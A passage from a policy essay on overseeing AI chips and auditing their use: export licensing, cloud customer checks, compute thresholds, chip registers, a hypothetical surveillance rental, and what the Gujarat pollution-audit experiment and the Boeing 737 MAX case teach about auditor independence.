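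A guarantee processor that can switch a chip off creates a further danger. Ansari points out that this power would favour the few states that produce chips, above all the United States, and that other countries would probably resist it. Some designers would require all or most of a chosen group of governments to approve certain actions. That would protect these governments from one another, but a country outside the group would have no vote on whether its hospitals' chips kept working. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement. Cankaya's design is safer in this respect because its sealed room issues a verdict without being able to turn anything off.

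## How hardware oversight compares with other AI regulation

No group of states appears to have agreed to inspections of this kind. For now, governments that want to influence how people use AI chips instead use measures such as licences, customer checks and rules for developers. Most of these depend on what companies report about their own or their customers' use of chips, such as who rents them and how long they ran.

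### Export licensing and the remote-access rule

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The US licensing system for AI chips long had a gap, because Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

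The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Under the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case. A foreign data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence before it starts supplying such a customer.

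The limit is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of all the chips that these customers can use. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so in H200s the limit comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer such customers up to 757 H200s without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses the same division to calculate limits for newer chips of 334 B200s, or four racks of 72 B300s. Chips at several sites count together if the sites share their work as a unified whole.

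The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. A company from Shenzhen could therefore apparently rent 5,000 H200s in Virginia. BIS also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks what a shop or a social network shows each user. The data centre must provide the computing only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Somebody would have to look at the tenant's work to know that the tenant uses the computing for nothing else.

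Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens to put people who evade the rule on the Entity List, and to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It reads a 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and WilmerHale notes that BIS wants violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past rentals "contestable". If BIS is right, some of the business that cloud companies in Southeast Asia considered lawful was illegal.

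In explaining the rule, BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are moral concerns as well as strategic ones. But whether a customer triggers the licence requirement depends mainly on where it is headquartered, and much less on what it wants to compute.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty, borrowed from banking, requires a cloud company to find out who its customers are, who owns and runs them, and what they want the computing for. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 imposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

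The remote-access rule brings back a narrower duty through the companies that sell the chips. BIS expects an exporter to obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers a tenant who trains models on the chips and then supplies them to companies in embargoed countries. An exporter may therefore have to ask about the data centre's customers and about those customers' customers.

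This should make sellers look more closely at their customers. When Megaspeed seemed unwilling to open some boxes, Nvidia could treat the refusal as a commercial matter. A similar refusal to name tenants would now count as evidence against Nvidia itself. The checks are still second-party, because the cloud company earns rent from the tenant it examines and the chipmaker earns money from the cloud company.

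Cloud companies already have much of the evidence they would need for oversight, because their billing records show which chips a customer used, how many and for how long. Ansari considers such records usable for oversight today, and describes a proposal under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. It also only separates training from other computing, so it may not distinguish a hospital's model from a secret police force's.

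### Training-compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the threshold doesn't forbid anything by itself.

Unlike TPP, the EU's threshold is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. The time a cluster needs to reach it is:

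days = 10^25 ÷ (chips × operations per second × share of peak speed × 86,400)

An H200 can do 9.895 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A Chinese company can rent at most 757 of them abroad without a licence. If training ran at 40% of the chips' top speed, they would take about 386 days to do 10^25 operations. The American limit would therefore let a company with no other chips train roughly one model a year at this scale from one data centre.

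Developers count their own operations, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical means of checking the figures. An auditor with access to a cluster's records could at least test whether a figure is plausible. For example, a developer might declare 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that had occupied 5,000 H200s for 100 days. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could have done about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about twice the declared figure. The developer would then have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause such as a failed run.

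The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Ansari reports that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. At that pace, growth in computing would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

### A register of chip owners

A chip register would work like a land registry. The maker would enter each chip's serial number at the first sale, and every later seller would report the new owner. An inspector would have reason to investigate if a chip was missing from the register or a registered chip could not be found. The draft Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a register, but no government appears to run a complete one yet.

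The remote-access rule creates something close to a partial register. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. In the first five countries, recipients with American headquarters or an American parent don't need a licence, but the supplier must report each month's shipments to BIS. The reports name the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That summary doesn't mention serial numbers. If the reports omit them too, BIS could tell that 5,000 H200s went to a company in Johor, but not whether the 5,000 in the company's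 data centre are the same ones.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Comparing the two would be useful because a data centre that has imported far more GPUs than its power supply could run may have sent some elsewhere.

A register would do much less about misuse than about diversion, because renting a chip to someone doesn't change its owner.

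### Audits of AI developers

An audit of a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic covers the company's models and conduct, with hardware as one component. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse and unintended behaviour of AI systems, theft of models and data, and wider social harms such as addiction. The auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

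Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. AAL-2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

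Hardware records could help an auditor move up these levels. The auditor should see how a developer allocates its computing power, but the developer supplies those figures unless somebody checks the machines. A developer could show an auditor all its declared models while training an undeclared one in a rented data center. An independent count of chips and the hours they run would make that harder to hide, much as it would under an agreement between states.

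Developers also need a reason to accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that public bodies will require audits when they buy AI, especially for health care and defence. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory could dismiss its outside auditor without breaking the law. The main attraction of a state measure such as Illinois's SB 315 is that a statute can penalise developers for refusing an audit.

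The table sets these instruments beside an independent hardware audit.

| Instrument | What it observes | Who checks | Who decides | Sanction | Ethical questions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Shipments and customers' headquarters | Exporter, then BIS | BIS | Refusal, penalties, blacklisting | Which countries' companies and armies should have the chips |
| Cloud KYC | Tenants' identity, owners and sometimes purpose | Cloud company | Cloud company | Tenant loses service; careless provider may lose chip supply | Who may rent, and for what if anyone asks |
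| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Developer | Regulator | Extra duties, and fines for ignoring them | Whether a large model is safe enough |
| Chip register | Owners and locations | Registrar, from owners' reports | Government that runs it | Depends on the law | Who holds how much computing power |
| Developer audit | Models, security and company conduct | Outside auditor | Company's board, sometimes a regulator | Lost customers; legal penalties where a law provides them | Misuse of models and harm to users |
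| Independent hardware audit | Chips, sites and use of capacity | Body with no commercial stake | Whoever receives the report | Lost supply, licence or certificate | Whatever its standard covers and records can show |

### Renting 5,000 accelerators to a surveillance contractor

Suppose a contractor asks to rent 5,000 H200 chips that a Malaysian cloud company has already installed in a Johor data center. The contractor is building a system for a country's interior ministry to track every resident of one of its cities by face and gait.

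If the contractor has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the cloud company needs a licence from BIS, because the chips have a combined TPP of 79,160,000, more than six times the limit. BIS can refuse, and a cloud company that went ahead anyway would risk losing its supply of chips. A licensing officer might refuse out of concern for the people in the city, since the US government has cited surveillance of minorities as a reason for its chip controls. But the officer might equally approve the rental if it seemed harmless to American security.

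Now suppose the contractor and its owners are in a country with no US arms embargo. The same cameras would track the same people, but the remote-access rule would no longer apply. BIS would probably hear of the contract only if the Malaysian company had to buy more chips for it. The company would need a licence for those chips because they would be going to Malaysia, and BIS might ask what they were for.

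The cloud company would learn about the project first, because the contractor has to identify itself to open an account. Under a full know-your-customer (KYC) duty, the contractor would also have to state its purpose. "Video analytics for public safety" would be true but would tell the company very little, so a conscientious compliance officer would ask who the final customer was. The company would then judge the answer itself, and it would lose the rent on 5,000 H200s if it turned the contractor away.

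A contractor from Shenzhen could also rent about 715 H200s from each of seven unconnected cloud companies, which would keep each rental below the limit of 757. BIS would count the chips together if the seven sites worked as a single system, for example to train one model. Matching faces needs less coordination, because each site could handle its own district of the city and send only the matches to the ministry. It's unclear whether BIS would treat such sites as a single system.

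The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would probably not apply. 5,000 H200s running at 40% of peak speed would reach it in about 58 days, but a model that only recognises faces and gaits normally needs far less training and isn't general-purpose. Separate articles of the AI Act restrict some biometric surveillance regardless of the amount of computing, but they wouldn't protect people in a city outside Europe. A register would correctly show that the Malaysian company owned 5,000 H200s in Johor both before and after the contract.

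Someone auditing a leading developer would notice the contractor only if the contractor used that developer's model, for example to let police officers search footage by typing a description. The auditor could then ask whether the developer enforced its own rules against such uses. The developer could end the contractor's access, but the contractor would keep the chips and could switch to a model that anyone can download.

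The cloud company can therefore stop the project in every version of the example, while BIS can stop it in only some. If the contractor's home country leaves BIS unable to stop the project, nobody with legal power over the chips has to consider the people in the city.

An independent hardware auditor could make the project much easier to detect. Besides counting chips, the auditor would compare the cloud company's invoices and allocation logs with the tenant list it gave its chip supplier. A shell company renting 5,000 chips would stand out, and the auditor could trace the payments to find out who was behind it. Network records would help too. If 100,000 street cameras each sent 2 megabits a second to the hall, the video would arrive as a steady 200 gigabits a second, which would be hard to explain as weather forecasting. An auditor working for several cloud companies could also combine their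 records, if its contracts allowed, and add up the seven small rentals.

The auditor could call the rental a violation only if a standard covered it. A standard based on the UN Guiding Principles might require a cloud company to investigate large contracts with police and interior ministries and to record its findings. The auditor could then report that the company had rented out 5,000 chips without asking who would be filmed. Nvidia could withhold the next delivery because of that report, even if no BIS rule applied.

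### Objections to governing through hardware

Better algorithms let developers do the same work with less computing. If training a given model took a tenth as many operations, the 58-day run on 5,000 H200s would take about six days and stay far below the EU's threshold. Developers can also get around thresholds by adapting an existing model or training a small one to imitate a large one, as Ansari notes. Regulators can adjust the thresholds, and owners of large clusters gain from better algorithms too, so the largest clusters should remain worth watching. This reasoning applies well to the most capable models but poorly to the surveillance contractor. If its software improved so much that it needed only 500 chips, the contractor could come from Shenzhen and still need no licence.

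Splitting work between providers causes a similar problem. A customer that one cloud company turns away can go to several others, perhaps in different countries. Software that recognises AI training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread out. Slow connections between distant sites slow down split training, though they matter less for running finished models. Cloud companies could report each customer's chip-hours to a common body that added them up. This would probably reveal when ordinary customers split their work, but the body would know how much computing every large company in the industry was using, and competitors and spies would want its records.

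Critics also fear that control over chips will concentrate power. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, by Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), quotes France's AI Commission, which said that Biden's order would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance" by slowing AI development abroad. Critics can now also point to the remote-access rule. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to bring advanced chips into its own country, whereas an American competitor in Malaysia needs only a supplier that files monthly reports. In defence of the rule, BIS can cite diversion cases in the region, and it can punish American owners more easily. But the rule also burdens Malaysian companies that diverted nothing, and they may lose customers to American competitors.

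Bernabei and colleagues discuss an international body that would check how countries use AI chips and spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. That would answer part of the complaint, because countries with few chips would get something in return for supporting the controls. Such a body could take too long to set up, though. The IAEA began work about 11 years after the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material. An independent auditor is a smaller step that might reduce American dominance a little if it reported to the Malaysian government as well as to BIS.

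The law also limits what inspectors may do. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud rentals, but the bill hasn't become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS had the authority to make every part of the new rule without it. If a court agreed, American controls could cover fewer rentals and go back to applying mainly to shipments.

Inspection inside a company's machines also raises questions about privacy and trade secrets. Bernabei and colleagues compare it with a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case, so the case never settled whether the government could compel Apple to help. A chipmaker ordered to log its customers' work for the government could raise much the same objection.

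Bernabei and colleagues propose collecting very little, such as whether a training run passed a threshold or occasional snapshots of a model's parameters, and never the training data. Reporting whether a run passed a threshold seems acceptable. But a full copy of the parameters is the model itself, and few developers would consider handing over their most valuable asset a small intrusion. Bernabei and colleagues also argue that the main obstacle is political, not technical. They are probably right about reading invoices and counting chips, but not yet about counting operations on the chip.

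A contract that makes inspections a condition of buying chips avoids some of these legal problems, because a cloud company that signed it would struggle to argue that the inspections are unlawful searches. The company's tenants would also have to agree, since the auditor would see records of their work. The company could require this consent in every lease, and a tenant that refused, such as an interior ministry, would have to get chips elsewhere.

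## Who could do the auditing and what keeps auditors truthful

A contract can require a cloud company to let an inspector in, but someone still has to choose and pay the inspector and notice if the report is false. Several kinds of organisation could do the inspections, but none combines the skill to examine a chip, the power to enter a warehouse and impartiality about the result.

### The candidates

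The table gives a rough judgement of each candidate.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Legal power | Cost | Likely conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Measuring chips, reading firmware | Whatever the client sends | Moderate | None | Low per batch | Wants the exporter's next order |
| Consultancy or accounting firm | Counting stock, tracing invoices and owners | By contract, in many countries | Weak if the client chooses it | None | High | Sells advice to the same clients |
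| State inspectors | Law and investigation, few chip engineers | Strong at home, by consent abroad | Strong towards companies, weak towards their own government | Fines, seizure, blacklisting | Met by taxpayers | National advantage, political pressure |
| Standards body | Writing requirements | Little | Depends on who sits on its committees | None | Low | Members' employers must meet the standard |
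| University or civil-society group | Engineering research, searching public records | Little without an invitation | Strong if its funders have no stake | None | Low | Research grants, donated chips, need for publicity |
| International agency | Would have to hire it | By treaty | Depends on its members | Reports to member states | High, and slow to start | Relies on the largest chip owners for money |

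Accounting firms are probably best placed to count chips. An independent check of Megaspeed would have been mostly ordinary stocktaking. Its 136,000 GPUs would fill 17,000 servers of eight, which ten people could scan in under four working days at one minute per server. But these firms also sell advice, so they may end up checking arrangements that their colleagues designed, as the consultant at KAUST might.

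A laboratory can test what a chip does but can't establish where it goes afterwards, and under the H200 rule the laboratory works for the exporter. Government inspectors are the only candidates who can impose fines, but BIS has too few of them. Standards bodies seldom inspect anything. They would be more useful writing requirements for others to apply, because a body that also sold certificates could earn more by setting an easy standard.

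Universities and civil-society groups can find out a lot without on-site access. IPVM found the Chinese police tenders that named Nvidia's chips, and Bloomberg's reporters used customs data to find the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. An international agency makes the most sense for checks between rival states, but it would need a treaty, which would take too long for a Malaysian cloud company that wants to prove its honesty next year.

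### Public bodies for the most sensitive checks

The work could be divided between public bodies and private firms according to how much damage a bad audit or a leak could do. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where the auditor saw secret information. Private firms did most of it where there were many products to check and the tests were routine, as with radio devices.

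Stein and colleagues recommend that, when AI developers are audited, public bodies take part directly in tests that examine the inner workings of the most dangerous models. They say private firms under public supervision should audit company governance and do most security audits.

The same reasoning applies fairly well to hardware. Firmware source code, circuit plans and records of what a tenant computes could do harm if they leaked, so a public body should handle them. Private auditors could scan serial numbers and compare invoices with electricity bills. The public body would accredit these auditors and repeat some of their work.

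Staffing is a difficulty. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. Auditing hardware is harder still because many of the chips are abroad. A data centre operator in Johor may be more willing to show its tenants' records to a private firm than to an American official. If so, the public team would have to be Malaysian or drawn from both countries.

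Stein and colleagues compare how nine industries arrange their audits, but they don't measure whether the audits were accurate. They assume that an arrangement works if it suits the industry's conditions. Researchers have measured audit accuracy in very few places, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

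Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these strict safeguards, some auditors evidently never took the measurements. Plants told researchers that they could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

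Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 plants that were eligible for audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and placed 233 of them at random in the new system for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. For the 233 plants, the researchers made four changes:

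- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

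Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. A narrow pass draws less attention than a suspiciously good result.

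Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit in the old system and about 5% in the new one. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore can't have come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Six months after the last audits, the plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the cut at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings,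 the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Plants just over the limit had little reason to cut, since a truthful report was unlikely to bring them a severe penalty. The board's inspectors threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

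Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without re-checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

That doubt matters because Gujarat's current system isn't the one the researchers tested, though it could be much better than the old one. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the organisation that funded the study, it still had not introduced on-site re-checks four years later. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on the idea and then kept letting factories certify themselves.

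### What carries over to chips

A cloud company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, just as a textile plant in Surat can. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally should help in both cases. So should setting a fee that covers the cost of the work, because an auditor who bids too little to cover a warehouse visit will probably skip it.

The stakes are very different, however. Suppose that an auditor cares only about money, that a re-check would expose a false report with probability q, and that exposure would cost the auditor L in lost business and penalties. The auditor then gains from lying if the bribe B is large enough:

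B > q × L

If 20% of audits were re-checked, as in Gujarat, and an auditor caught lying would lose $10 million, a bribe above $2 million would exceed the auditor's expected loss. At $27,000 each, the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed would be worth $1.35 billion, so a smuggler could pay that bribe with less than 0.2% of their value. Chip audits therefore need more frequent re-checks than Gujarat's, and an auditor who lies should risk prison as well as lost fees. Sending teams from two firms would also help, since the smuggler would have to bribe both.

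Paying auditors for accuracy is also harder. Factories in Gujarat polluted so often that re-checks soon contradicted an auditor who invented clean results. Most data centres probably have all their chips, so an auditor who always reports "all present" without checking would usually be right. The organisation that assigns the auditor could test for this by planting errors, such as adding 20 invented serial numbers to the list for a hall and leaving 20 real ones off. An auditor who then claims to have scanned every chip and found a perfect match is lying. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the employee reports it.

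A pollution re-check ten days later can still find much the same result, but the owner of a data centre could move servers in or out within that time. So the second count of chips should follow within hours, or use records that the owner can't alter.

Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants. Hardware audits would have only a few clients, all very large, and perhaps a handful of qualified auditors, so assigning auditors at random would offer less protection. Gujarat's board could also have a plant's electricity cut off. BIS can't do that to a data centre in Johor, but it can stop the next delivery of chips.

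### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Public supervision can fail as well, particularly when a regulator delegates its work to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some manufacturers to do parts of aircraft certification on its behalf. According to the FAA, Boeing's unit for this work is an independent group that represents the agency within the company. But the unit's members work for Boeing, so it makes first-party checks with state authority.

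Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A new flight-control system called MCAS contributed to both. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reviewed the aircraft's certification at the request of the transport secretary and members of Congress. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. However, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

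Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) pressed the FAA to implement without delay. The FAA also agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. In 2019 the FAA had also taken back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and Boeing went without it for more than six years, according to Fortune (2025). From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, under a limited delegation announced by the FAA (2025). In July 2026 Boeing regained the power for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

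Airways points out that these certificates cover individual aircraft, not the design. The problem with MCAS was in the design, and a later approval addresses that problem more directly. The FAA (2026) said when it certified the MAX-7 in August 2026 that it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

A regulator that takes work back from a company may still not be independent of it. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. They also said that senior FAA officials may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

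Boeing's unit at least had formal duties to the regulator, unlike the Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed. If the Chip Security Act passes and BIS accepts cloud companies' certificates for their own chips, BIS will need enough engineers to repeat some of the companies' checks, and someone outside BIS should be able to examine how it uses those engineers.

### A design for hardware audits

Suppose a cloud company in Johor buys 10,000 H200s. The evidence from Gujarat and Boeing suggests that neither the company nor Nvidia should choose the auditor. A separate body should pick one at random from the accredited firms that have no conflict of interest.

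Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI developers, modelled on the US non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A similar body could oversee the auditors of AI chips. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it oversees audits of chips in Malaysia, its board should include Malaysians, or it will look like part of BIS.

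India's national rules for environmental audits already include random assignment (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They also bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project, accepting gifts, or auditing their own work. A similar rule for chips would stop a consultancy from verifying a data centre whose controls it had designed. Brundage and colleagues would add a cooling-off period for people who move between a company and its auditor, in either direction. Assignments should probably last two or three years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a large data centre keeps its records.

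A small charge on each chip sale could pay for the audits. A levy of 0.1% on the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported would have raised $4.6 million, which should be plenty for several full counts. The central body would pay each auditor a fixed fee plus a bonus for finding planted errors. The bonus should not depend on how many chips are found missing, or auditors would have a reason to exaggerate.

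The auditor would need the same access as an independent inspector at Megaspeed, plus the company's invoices and allocation logs. Private auditors should not have access to tenants' data and models. If the logs contain signs of a forbidden use, a small public team could examine the relevant records on site and take away only its conclusion. India's rules give auditors a right of entry when the government assigns the audit. In Johor, a law or the sales contract would have to grant that right.

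The auditor should send its count to the central body on the day of the visit, before the company can bargain over it. The company should then have perhaps ten days to correct factual errors. BIS, the Malaysian government and the central body would receive the full report. Nvidia needs to know only whether it may make the next delivery, because seeing the invoices would reveal which customers rent rival chips.

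The public could see the name of the site, the date, the standard, the auditor, the result and any refusal of access. The exact layout of the halls should remain secret. The central body should publish how often each auditor missed a planted error, so that Nvidia and other users know how much to trust each auditor's reports.

An auditor who knowingly signs a false count, or signs without counting, should be liable for fines and damages, and the individuals responsible should face prosecution. An auditor who followed the procedure but was fooled by replica servers should not be liable. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice. Without it, the few qualified firms may refuse the work. The cloud company should remain liable for its own conduct regardless of what the auditor certifies.

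A firm could earn accreditation by counting the hardware in a test hall where the central body has hidden discrepancies. India's rules are a useful model for overseeing auditors once they are accredited. Registration lasts five years, the register is public, and the government can suspend or permanently bar an auditor after a hearing. In the US, by contrast, BIS can disqualify an H200 testing lab without giving a reason.

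Under another of India's rules, a government official's report is final when the official and an auditor disagree. That would be a mistake for chips, because the official may be wrong or under pressure. A disagreement about a count should instead lead to a recount in front of both. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also argues that the rules' gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could damage auditors' credibility.

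### The charge that audits only lend legitimacy

Critics of auditing argue that a certificate can make a company look responsible, satisfy its customers and weaken the case for stricter rules, while the company carries on as before. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that audits of AI developers could become a "checkbox exercise".

Gujarat's old system supports the critics. For more than a decade, factories paid for audits, and much of what the auditors reported was false. The manufacturers asked the High Court to end the scheme, arguing that the board had never done anything with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to make sure the data did not "collect dust", according to a Harvard Kennedy School case study (2016).

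The experiment is also the best evidence against the critics. The new system produced more truthful reports and cleaner water in the same state and under the same pollution limits. So audits can change conduct when the auditor has reason to tell the truth and the regulator is known to punish the violations the auditor finds. But most of the improvement was at plants that already faced severe penalties. If BIS acts only on large diversions, even honest audits may do little about a data centre that loses 200 chips.

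The critics' concern about stricter rules remains, since better audits could make a certificate even more persuasive. Each certificate should therefore list what the auditor did not examine, such as what tenants use the hardware for, and inspectors should keep their power to visit certified sites. India's environment ministry, for example, describes private audits as a supplement to its own inspections.

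The method used in Gujarat could test whether hardware audits change anything. The central body could choose at random which data centres to audit in the first two years, then make surprise inspections of all data centres, audited or not. If the audited sites had as many missing chips as the rest, the money would be better spent on more inspectors for BIS and its counterparts abroad.
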